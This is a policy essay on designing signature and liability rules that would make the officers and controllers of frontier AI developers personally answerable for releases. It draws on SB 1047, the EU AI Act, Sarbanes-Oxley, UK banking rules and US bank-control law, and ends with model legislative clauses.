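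The bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. That would probably rule out a state requirement that a developer's technology chief sign a published safety report. A rule aimed at the developer's controller might survive, because the bill defines a developer as an entity that builds, trains or owns a model, and a shareholder in that entity may do none of these. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the federal bill would take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

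### Who counts as the provider under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". A company is a provider if it develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The threshold in the American texts is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The Act has no revenue threshold, so there is no need to add up affiliates' revenue.

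This definition can cover a parent company that the American laws would not. If Tarn Models trains a model and Tarn Holdings sells it in Europe under its own brand, Tarn Holdings has had a model developed and put it on the market, so it can be the provider. If Tarn Models sells the model under its own name, Tarn Holdings has no duties as a provider. Marsh would not be the provider in either case.

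A parent's size could matter more when the European Commission sets a fine. The maximum for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the laboratory with $40 million in revenue, 3% is $1.2 million, so the limit would be €15 million. If the Commission counted the parent's $300 billion, the limit would be $9 billion. EU competition law often treats a parent and the subsidiary it controls as one business for fines. But the AI Act's clause on general-purpose models refers to the turnover of "providers", so a parent would have grounds to contest the larger figure.

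The Act does require a signature for high-risk AI systems, such as some systems used in hiring. The provider must draw up a declaration that the system complies with the law, giving the name and position of the person who signs it and stating on whose behalf they sign. The Act has no equivalent requirement for general-purpose models.

### The signature clause in California's SB 1047

California came close to adopting a signature rule for frontier models in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required an annual statement of compliance signed by the developer's "chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". Two features of this clause changed or disappeared over the following year.

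The first was the threat of prosecution. Before August 2024, the bill required developers to submit a certification under penalty of perjury to a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. Critics, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. Wiener replied that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. He was right about the law, but an officer might still have hesitated to swear to a prediction about a new model.

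In August, the legislature removed the perjury wording and the new agency. The final bill required a signed statement to the state's attorney general and relied on civil penalties. The statement had to contain:

1. an assessment of the critical harms the model could cause;
2. an assessment of the risk that complying with the bill would not be enough to prevent them;
3. a description of how the signing officer had checked compliance, including the materials they reviewed and the testing behind the statement.

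The last item would have made the signature more useful, because an officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to say so, and the attorney general could have compared that statement with the company's records. Officers had more reason to fear lying under the perjury version, but the list in the final version made it harder to sign without checking first.

Neither version would have required Marsh to sign. The clause set a minimum rank for the signatory, so Tarn Models could have had Iyer, its technology chief, sign every year. Even at Meta, where Zuckerberg is both controller and chief executive, the technology chief could have signed instead.

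A separate clause of SB 1047 required courts to ignore the legal separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had arranged their structure to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability, and if that structure hindered the collection of penalties or damages or the granting of a court order. This could have made a parent pay for its laboratory's violations, but only after the state proved why the group had chosen its structure. A parent that had set up its laboratory years earlier for ordinary tax reasons would have been fairly safe.

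Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His message mainly objected that the bill selected models by cost and size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. It did not criticise the signature clause, so the veto is only weak evidence that a signature rule is politically impossible.

The clause did not return in SB 53, which California passed the next year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill does not require an officer's signature. To meet objections, the legislature had also removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois brought back the audit and requires a signature from the auditor rather than a company officer.

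New York also weakened its penalties with a 2026 amendment that cut the maximums by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment replaced a test based on computing with the $500 million revenue threshold.

SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This partly serves the purpose of a signature rule, because a company that lies in its safety report can be penalised. But the attorney general would bring the case against the company, and no individual has to sign the claim beforehand.

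### Companies as signatories

The legal entity that signs a voluntary code is the one making the promise. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

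The Commission's public list uses familiar company names and does not identify the people who signed. "Google" could mean Google LLC, the American company, or one of its European subsidiaries, and the list does not include Alphabet. "OpenAI" is even less precise, because the company restructured a few months later, creating OpenAI Group PBC. To establish who is bound, an analyst would need each company's signed form, with the entity's full legal name and the position of the person acting for it.

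xAI's ownership changed after it signed. SpaceX bought xAI's parent in February 2026, about six months later. xAI's commitments continued, but buying a company does not make the new owner a party to its subsidiary's promises. If SpaceX moved the Grok team and its models into another subsidiary, that company would have to sign separately or show that it had taken over xAI's commitments. The AI Act's own duties would apply to whichever company was then the provider.

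The code's safety chapter asks signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, including oversight by the board or another suitable independent body. OpenAI could cite its Foundation's safety committee as its oversight body. xAI would have more difficulty because the relevant board is SpaceX's, and SpaceX is not a signatory.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". NDTV Profit listed their companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) described commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

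Two of the six companies named are subsidiaries. Alphabet owns Google, and SpaceX owns xAI. Press accounts do not establish whether the executives signed for the subsidiary, the parent or the whole group. For Google and xAI, the answer would determine which board has to set up the committee. A committee of Alphabet's directors would answer to the shareholders who elect them, including Page and Brin, while Alphabet could replace the members of a Google committee at any time.

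Even if Zuckerberg or Musk had signed in person, the commitment would bind Meta or xAI, and neither man would have promised anything about how he votes his shares. The accord could still influence them, because a president who considers it morally binding can criticise a founder by name. That pressure depends on who is president and how much the founder needs the government's goodwill.

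## How other industries make owners and senior people answerable

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't make the person who controls a developer personally answerable for a release. Older laws on company accounts, banking, food and pollution come close to doing so. Some require a named person to sign or take on a duty, some require owners to get permission before they gain control, and some impose liability after harm.

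### Signing for the accounts: Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom whose chief executives said they had not known about them. Section 302, as printed on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, covers the principal executive and financial officers "or persons performing similar functions". Under the rule that put it into effect, the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, each of them must certify every such report. The officer states that:

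1. they have reviewed the report;
2. as far as they know, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and presents the company's finances fairly;
3. they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and designed them so that important information about the company and its subsidiaries reaches them;
4. they have evaluated those controls and reported the result;
5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

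The third and fourth statements make it harder to plead ignorance, because the officer has claimed to have a working system for finding things out.

Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate, backed by criminal penalties. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. Both offences require knowledge, so an officer who signs carelessly commits neither.

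Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first to stand trial on such a charge. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, and several testified that he had directed it. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. In 2009, a judge in a shareholders' civil suit, which had a lower standard of proof, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

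Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive of a listed group's parent company to certify the group's accounts, so Sundar Pichai certifies accounts that include Google DeepMind's. Like any rule that the chief executive must sign, it does not cover controllers without an executive post, such as Larry Page and Sergey Brin. It would not cover Marsh either, unless Marsh was in effect doing the chief executive's job at Tarn Holdings. Private companies with no publicly traded securities are generally exempt.

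### Named duties: the UK's Senior Managers Regime

A British parliamentary commission on banking standards complained in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers Regime followed in March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

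A bank must have a named individual in each senior management function, such as chief executive or head of risk, and a regulator must approve most of them before they start. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager without showing that they knew about the breach, but it must show that they failed to take the steps a reasonable person in that job would have taken.

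In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready for the bank's move to a new computer platform. TSB had moved its customers in April 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts for weeks. The supplier, which built and ran the platform, belonged to Sabadell, the Spanish bank that then owned TSB. The regulators have announced no fine against anyone at Sabadell.

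British regulators have tried for years to hold people at a bank's parent company answerable. CMS Law-Now's *Individual approval for "group" personnel* (2012) describes a 2009 rule change that covered a parent's senior managers if the bank's board regularly took their decisions into account, and a 2010 proposal for a separate "parent entity" role. The current version is the Group Entity Senior Manager function, known as SMF7. It applies to anyone at a parent or sister company, in Britain or abroad, who has significant influence over how the bank runs its regulated business.

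The FCA's handbook explains what counts as influence using the example of a group's finance chief. The group's finance chief is probably outside the function if they set broad policy and the bank's own finance chief weighs each proposal on its merits. They are probably inside it if they give instructions, as Marsh plainly did with the release date for Tarn Models, or make "proposals" that everyone expects the bank to follow.

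The FCA's version would still not cover Marsh, because it applies only to officers and employees of a group company. Under the handbook, a parent company cannot hold the function itself, and a shareholder in the parent can hold it only if they are also its director, officer or employee.

The PRA closed part of this gap on 24 April 2026, when its version began to also cover a bank's controllers and their representatives, even if they have no board seat. The guidance in the PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) gives the example of a controller who has material influence over strategy and directs the decisions of the bank's senior executives. A controller who only attends board meetings as a non-executive director is less likely to be covered.

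The PRA expects to include only controllers with "continued and sustained" involvement or influence in the day-to-day management of the business. This limit is sensible for a bank, which makes thousands of decisions a week, but unsuitable for a frontier AI developer, which may release only a few major models a year. Marsh could leave Tarn Models alone for eleven months and then make the year's most important decision. A similar rule would probably not cover Page and Brin as ordinary directors of Alphabet, although Brin's reported return to hands-on work on the Gemini models would bring him closer to being covered.

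A bank first decides who holds the function, but the PRA can also identify someone, and the bank should then apply for that person's approval without delay. Five respondents to a 2025 consultation objected to this power, and six said the proposals as a whole would make Britain less attractive to business. The PRA replied in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) that it would use the power only in exceptional cases and after close discussion. Extending the function to controllers drew much less opposition, perhaps because the PRA already vets the reputation and experience of anyone who acquires control of a bank.

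More changes are likely. In October 2026, the regulators proposed to abolish the certification regime, under which firms vet less senior staff every year, and to replace advance approval with notification for several senior roles, including the chairs of some board committees. The PRA has just extended SMF7 to owners, but Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) adds that the FCA would narrow its own version for firms that only it regulates. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), and many of the changes depend on a bill that was still before Parliament.

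### Approving the owner: American bank control

American banking law regulates a bank's owners even when no one has done anything wrong. A company needs the Federal Reserve's approval before it gains control of a bank. The Federal Reserve can then examine the company, and the company must be ready to support the bank with money.

Mayer Brown's *US Federal Reserve Board Approves Final Rule Significantly Revising Control Rules* (2020) sets out the test. A company controls a bank if it:

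1. owns, controls or can vote 25% or more of any class of the bank's voting securities, directly or through others;
2. controls the election of a majority of the directors in any way; or
3. exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies, as the Federal Reserve finds after notice and a hearing.

The 25% test in bank holding company law covers holders that the 50% merger-notification test misses. At Anthropic, both the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds all of Class T, and Founder LLC, which has 50.1% of the general votes, would count as controllers, without anyone having to decide whose director fills the seventh seat. At Alphabet, if Page and Brin split their 52.7% of the votes about evenly, each has roughly 26%, just over the line. That law covers companies and long-lasting trusts, not individuals, but a companion statute requires an individual who crosses the same 25%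 line to notify the regulator, which can object.

The third part of the test used to depend on decades of letters and informal advice. In 2020, the Federal Reserve wrote down when it would presume control below 25%. The rule has four tiers of voting ownership, as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Finalizes Rule to Clarify Bank Control Determinations* (2020) reported, and Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Final Rule for Determining “Control* (2020) counts nine kinds of relationship that can trigger a presumption. These are three of them:

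| Investor's share of a voting class | Share of board seats that triggers the presumption | Business with the investor, as a share of the bank's revenue or expenses | Senior managers shared with the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Half or more | No limit | No limit |
| 5% to 9.99% | A quarter or more | 10% or more | Two or more, or the chief executive |
| 10% to 14.99% | A quarter or more | 5% or more | Two or more, or the chief executive |
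| 15% to 24.99% | A quarter or more | 2% or more | Any |

Under these rules, the larger an investor's stake, the more limited its other ties to the company must be to avoid a presumption of control. Suppose an investor has 12% of the votes in Tarn Models and sells it computing power that makes up 6% of Tarn's expenses. The regulator would presume that the investor controls Tarn. If the investor cut its stake to 9% and had no other significant ties, the regulator would no longer presume control.

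The rule also sets out how passive investors can avoid being treated as having control. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Final Rule Provides a Clearer Path for Investors*, the Federal Reserve presumes that an investor with less than 10% of every voting class has no control, unless one of the other presumptions applies. Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve's Final Rule on Control* notes that an investor with under 5% of the votes gets much more flexibility, even with non-voting interests of up to 33%.

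Investors arrange their holdings around these thresholds. In April 2017, before the current rule, Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway said it would sell about nine million Wells Fargo shares to keep its stake in the bank below 10%. It had found that the commitments the Federal Reserve wanted before allowing a larger stake would restrict its business with the bank. Such sales are partly avoidance, but they also serve the rule's purpose, because an investor who wants to avoid regulation has to give up some influence.

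The tiers would work less well for AI, where a supplier with no votes can have a lot of power. Google holds non-voting shares in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and the table sets no limit on business ties for an investor with less than 5% of the votes. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* points out that the Federal Reserve could still find a controlling influence based on the facts of a case, but only after a formal process.

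### Liability after harm

*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) is the leading American case on a parent company that takes part in its subsidiary's harmful conduct. Ott Chemical, a subsidiary of the company later called Bestfoods, had polluted its site in Michigan. Federal law requires the "operator" of a polluting plant to pay for the cleanup. The Supreme Court held that owning the subsidiary, choosing its directors and supervising its budget did not make the parent an operator. The parent would be liable if it had itself managed the plant's pollution-related operations, such as waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules.

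This is hard to prove when people hold posts at both companies. The Court presumed that someone who was an officer of both acted for the subsidiary when dealing with the subsidiary's business. But it sent the case back for a lower court to examine the role of a man named Williams, who worked only for the parent and had played a large part in the plant's environmental affairs. A parent can therefore protect itself by also giving its people posts at the subsidiary. Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, so a court using this approach would start by assuming that he acted for Google when he gave orders about a Google model.

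Under US food and drug law, senior officers can be convicted personally for their company's violations, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 shops and 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse and then in its Baltimore one, and wrote to him. When they returned to Baltimore, they still found evidence of rodents. Park said he had delegated the problem to dependable people, but the Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine. Officers are guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to use it, even if they didn't know about the violation. They have a defence if they were powerless to prevent it.

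This doctrine can reach an owner who is active in the business. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, Jack DeCoster, who owned the egg producer Quality Egg, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, pleaded guilty and were each sentenced to three months in prison. Prosecutors had found no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. The "powerless" defence looks hopeless for Marsh, who could have stopped the release with one phone call. But Marsh could argue that the doctrine is meant for people with responsibility inside the company. It also applies only under certain statutes, mostly those that protect public health and safety.

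Under Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, anyone who "directly or indirectly" controls a person who breaks the Act is liable to the same extent, unless the controller acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. The SEC defines control as the power to direct management and policies through votes, contract or otherwise. Courts disagree about whether an investor must prove that the controller took part in the violation. The federal appeals court that covers California does not require this, while the one that covers New York requires some culpable participation. Both courts require that the controlled person broke securities law, so the controller of a company that built a dangerous model would not be liable under this section if the company had told its investors the truth about it.

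Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a director's duties also apply, as far as they can, to a shadow director, meaning someone without the title whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act" on. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that the instructions need not cover everything the company does, and that the person need not hide their influence. But a single instruction is not enough, and courts generally look for influence over most of the board, not just the chief executive. The Act also exempts parent companies, such as Alphabet, from a shadow director's general duties towards their own subsidiaries, but it does not exempt individuals.

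Under EU competition law, the European Commission may presume that a parent company has decisive influence over the conduct of a subsidiary it wholly owns. The parent has to prove otherwise, and rarely does. The Commission fined Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, €20.99 million together with several subsidiaries that had joined a cartel in an animal-feed vitamin, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the parent's liability in 2009.

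The presumption can also apply to an owner that controls all the votes without owning the whole company. In 2021, the same court upheld the liability of the bank Goldman Sachs for a cable maker that one of its funds had owned. The fund had sold part of its stake but kept control of all the votes, which the court treated like full ownership. If an owner lets outsiders hold a real share of the votes, the presumption no longer applies and the Commission has to prove actual influence. The presumption would apply to Tarn Holdings, which owns all of Tarn Models, but not to Marsh, which has 60% of the votes in Tarn Holdings.

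### Whether signing or a named duty changes what people do

In June 2002, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required executives to certify their companies' financial reports, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. Two studies of how share prices moved as the statements came in reached different conclusions. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors hardly reacted. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen, Liao and Mishra, 2006) found that the shares of companies whose officers signed rose slightly. Both studies measured what investors believed, so neither could show that executives had behaved differently.

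In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys studied the accounts of thousands of American companies from 1987 to 2005. Managers' use of accounting adjustments to flatter profits rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, then fell. But managers turned to methods that are harder for an auditor to challenge, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study can't separate the effect of making executives sign for the accounts from the effects of the rest of the Act or the alarm over Enron's collapse. It does suggest that executives who must sign for one thing may turn to other methods that their signature doesn't cover.

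The main British evidence is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms and their senior managers, and received about 120 replies to most questions. It also surveyed its own supervisors, held interviews and looked at regulatory records. The survey results and the records support rather different conclusions.

| What people said | What the records showed |
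|---|---|
| 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better | Firms reported disciplinary action for breaking the conduct rules against senior managers 16 times in about four and a half years, with about 7,850 senior posts in the system |
| 97% of firms said they had built the regime into their ordinary practices to some degree | Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious risk events from 2014 to 2018, but the data did not confirm that the regime had added to this |
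| About 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account | The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016 |

The PRA urged caution about the survey results because firms were answering their own regulator. Lindsay Reid's article *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* adds that the sample was less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions covered. The FCA had also taken little enforcement action. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reported 34 investigations, of which 11 had closed without action and one had led to a fine.

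Few penalties could mean that managers behaved well or that nobody investigated closely. A survey by the independent Banking Standards Board slightly supports the first explanation. In 2016, 58% of bank employees agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially if things went wrong, rising to 66% by 2019. The respondents had less reason to please a regulator, but the survey covered a wider group by 2019, and banks had changed in other ways since the crisis. The regime also began for all British banks at once, so there was no similar group of banks without it to compare them with.

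There is better evidence that giving senior managers named duties helps regulators do their job than that it changes how those managers behave. Supervisors at the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority increasingly asked banks to name the senior manager responsible for fixing each major risk, so they knew whom to call.

### What AI law could borrow

A chief executive can certify accounts because accounting standards define what the numbers mean and outside auditors check them. No accepted standard yet defines when a frontier model is safe enough to release. An officer who certified that its risks were acceptable would mostly be giving an opinion, and under a rule like section 906 a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer did not believe it. It is easier to certify facts, such as which tests the company ran, what the results were and whether the officer read them. The Sarbanes-Oxley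 statement about internal controls could also be adapted, since whether test results reach an executive before a release is a matter of fact.

The Senior Managers Regime and bank control law both rest on licences. A bank that lets someone hold a senior post without approval, or an owner who takes control without it, puts the bank's licence at risk. None of the American frontier AI laws requires a licence to train or release a model. New York's ownership filing comes closest, but the state cannot refuse an owner it distrusts. An AI law could adopt the bank test's definition of control now, but approving controllers would require a new legal power and an agency with the staff to use it.

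Cost is less of an obstacle for a rule on frontier developers than it was in finance, because such a rule might cover a few dozen people. The British financial regime covers about 139,000, and the FCA puts the yearly cost of complying with it at £434.5 million, according to Katten.

A bigger gap is that no inspector has a general right to examine an unreleased AI model. Park's conviction began with officials who inspected two warehouses and told him what they had found. Without them, prosecutors would have had no violation to hold him responsible for. Illinois's audits would partly fill the gap in AI inspection from 2028, as would the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act if Congress passed it.

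Liability after harm needs the fewest new institutions, because a legislature could copy section 20(a) or the *Akzo Nobel* presumption into an AI statute without creating a regulator. The controller would be liable only if someone below it broke a clear duty. The presumption would suit Alphabet and SpaceX, which own their laboratories and could pay a large fine. It would do little at Anthropic, because the trust has hardly any money of its own. Making the five trustees pay personally might mainly discourage careful people from serving.

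## Writing a signature rule that reaches the person who decides

Several people proposed in 2025 and 2026 to make individuals at AI companies personally accountable for dangerous decisions, and most of the proposals targeted executives. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026), an investor in Anthropic and xAI, called for legal consequences for leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators. He left open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

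Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on AI agents that hack (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Murphy said it would make "the heads of big AI companies" develop responsibly or face prison (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Representative Ro Khanna wanted liability or criminal penalties for anyone who creates an AI that does illegal things (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026). Marsh does not head Tarn Models and did not create its model, so Marsh could escape both proposals unless a court read them broadly.

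### Which decisions need a signature

SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have required one signed statement a year. That takes little work, but if the responsible person signs in January and the company releases the model in June, the signature has no effect on the release. If a rule instead requires a signature for each covered decision, the person signs while the signature can still affect that decision.

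A developer can't sign for everything, though. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Signing for each one would soon become routine. It makes more sense to record the earlier choices and require signatures only for covered decisions.

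The law also has to set a size below which no signature is required. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the conditions in developers' own policies for halting development and deployment, and a law could borrow them. But a company can loosen its own policy, so the law needs its own minimum, such as the 10²⁶ computing operations in the American texts.

A signature rule is hard to apply to continuing a training run, because the run goes on without anyone having to decide that it should. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an AI agent's instructions should expire unless a named owner renews them, and the same idea would work here. A signature could cover 60 days of training, or less if safety staff formally object, and then someone would have to sign again.

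The rule should require a record of any halt but no signature in advance, so that stopping isn't slower than carrying on. It should require a signature to lift a halt. OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July 2026, three days after its agents had crashed a server, and a signature would have identified whoever judged it safe to resume.

### Who signs

There are three designs worth comparing:

- **Officer design:** a senior officer of the developer signs.
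- **Controller design:** the officer signs, and each controller also signs that it has not overridden the safety process, or discloses that it has.
- **Last-word design:** whoever had the last word on the decision signs, as shown by a record that the developer must keep.

The officer design is the easiest to apply. Anyone can find out who the technology chief is, and that person understands the tests. But it does not cover Marsh, and it is weaker if the company can choose who signs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, under which "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" make the final decision on deployment. A law that included "or their delegates" would allow a company to let almost anyone sign.

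The controller design makes Marsh either tell the truth or lie in writing. But it depends on a definition of control, which lawyers will argue about. It can also fail to cover an override by someone who is not a controller, such as a hired chief executive.

The last-word design applies to whoever makes the final decision, so it needs no definition of control. It builds on a proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues to record, before anyone acts, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still stop it. The public summary would name anyone who overrode a warning. To protect junior staff, only an independent supervisor would receive the names of those who objected. Three of the proposal's authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in the idea. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues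 (2025) also propose safety documentation as a basis for accountability, drawing on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

The record may be incomplete, because the employees who keep it may not want to write down that the founder overruled them. I would therefore not rely on the last-word design alone.

 The controller's own statement is a useful second check, because it doesn't depend on a subordinate's courage.

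### What the signer attests

The signer should attest to facts, not to an opinion that the model is safe. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Dario Amodei promised on the day Anthropic went public to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He may well mean it, but the promise has no test, date or threshold, so a regulator could hardly show that he had broken it even if a law had made him sign it.

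The signer could instead state:

1. which tests the developer ran and what they found;
2. what the safety staff advised, in their own words;
3. that the signer received both before the decision;
4. whether anyone pressed for a change in the advice or the decision, and who it was.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) criticizes AI companies for reporting their own safety evaluations without independent verification or personal liability for misrepresentation. An outside auditor could verify the test results and the advice. Pressure from above is harder to audit, because the evidence may be in private messages or someone's memory.

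### What the signer must have known

Suppose Tarn's safety staff report a failed test, but a manager leaves it out of the summary that goes to Iyer. Iyer signs that the model passed. Whether Iyer has broken the law depends on the standard of knowledge:

| Standard | Is Iyer liable? |
|---|---|
| Knowing | No, because Iyer believed the statement |
| Reckless | Only if Iyer realised that the summary might well be wrong and signed anyway |
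| Had reason to know | Yes, if a careful officer would have asked for the full results |
| Strict | Yes, whatever Iyer knew |

The Hawley–Murphy bill mixes these standards. MeriTalk reports that the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable for lacking reasonable safeguards if they "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack. Either rule would change the usual American position. According to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), officers and directors are not normally liable for their company's violations unless they take a direct part or completely neglect their supervisory duties.

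A reasonable compromise is to make it a crime to knowingly sign a false statement, and to impose civil penalties when the signer only had reason to doubt it. Strict liability would punish Iyer for the manager's deceit, and few careful people would take the job.

### The penalty

Dario Amodei held about 245 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express, though that figure may include some stock options. The shares were worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price given in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would be 0.005% of that value. A fine on a controller therefore has to rise with the value of their shares, and the law has to stop the company from paying it.

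Other penalties may work better. A ban on holding office would matter to Iyer but not to Marsh, who holds no office at Tarn Models. Suspending Marsh's votes for a year would remove the power Marsh had misused without affecting staff or customers. Florida's attorney general has proposed much less targeted criminal sanctions, which include the power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

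The drafter also has to decide what happens if a controller refuses to sign. If refusal blocked the release, every controller would gain a veto, even a fund that had only overlooked the request. A better rule would let the release go ahead after a short delay and punish refusal as severely as a false statement.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that any review should judge how someone made a decision, not how it turned out. Reviewers would check whether that person disclosed the evidence, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. People judged by outcomes may act like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

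### When a new signature is due

A signature covers one decision, but a training run or internal use of a model can continue for months afterwards. Four events should require a new one:

- **A merger.** xAI's top company changed twice in eleven months, so a statement from its owner in early 2025 would have been out of date by April.
- **A charter change.** The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no Class F share, and a statement based on it would have left out Founder LLC.
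- **A new controller.** KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone not bound by its mission obtains the Class T stock. Its directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but the new holder should sign too.
- **An overridden halt.** The person who overrode it should sign before work resumes.

The old signature should lapse as soon as the event happens. If the law allowed 30 days to replace it, a new owner could order a release on the second day under the old signature. An exception is fair when an investor crosses a threshold without the developer's knowledge.

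### Two model clauses

These clauses are illustrations, and a legislature would need to add definitions, penalties and an enforcement agency.

**Illustration: controller design**

> 1. Before a covered decision takes effect, the developer must ask each controller for a signed statement, and the controller must provide it within ten days.
> 2. The controller must state either (a) that it has not instructed or pressed anyone to change or ignore safety advice on the decision, rewarded anyone for doing so, or removed anyone for giving that advice; or (b) that it has done any of these things, giving the date, the advice, what it did and why.
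> 3. If safety staff have advised against the decision, the developer must not carry it out until it has every statement or the ten days have passed.
> 4. "Controller" means any individual, company, trust or other body that, directly or indirectly, alone or acting with others, (a) holds 25% or more of the votes, or of any class of voting shares, in the developer or a company above it; (b) can appoint or remove a majority of the directors of the developer or such a company; or (c) can require or block a covered decision under a contract or special share.
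> 5. A corporation with shareholders must sign through its chief executive. Any other body must sign through one member, and each of its trustees, directors or voting members must also sign for their own conduct.

**Illustration: last-word design**

> 1. Before a covered decision takes effect, the developer must record the safety advice and, in order, each approval, refusal and instruction, with the name of the person who gave it.
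> 2. The decider must sign the record before the decision takes effect. "Decider" means the person, inside or outside the developer, whose approval or instruction settled the decision. If a body settled it by vote, each member who voted for it must sign.
> 3. Anyone who receives an oral instruction must write it down and send a copy to the person who gave it. Nobody may act on the instruction until that person confirms it in writing.
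> 4. Anyone who acts on an unconfirmed instruction must sign as a decider. The person who gave the instruction remains liable as a decider.
> 5. Nobody may punish a person for making an accurate entry.

### Who would sign at five companies

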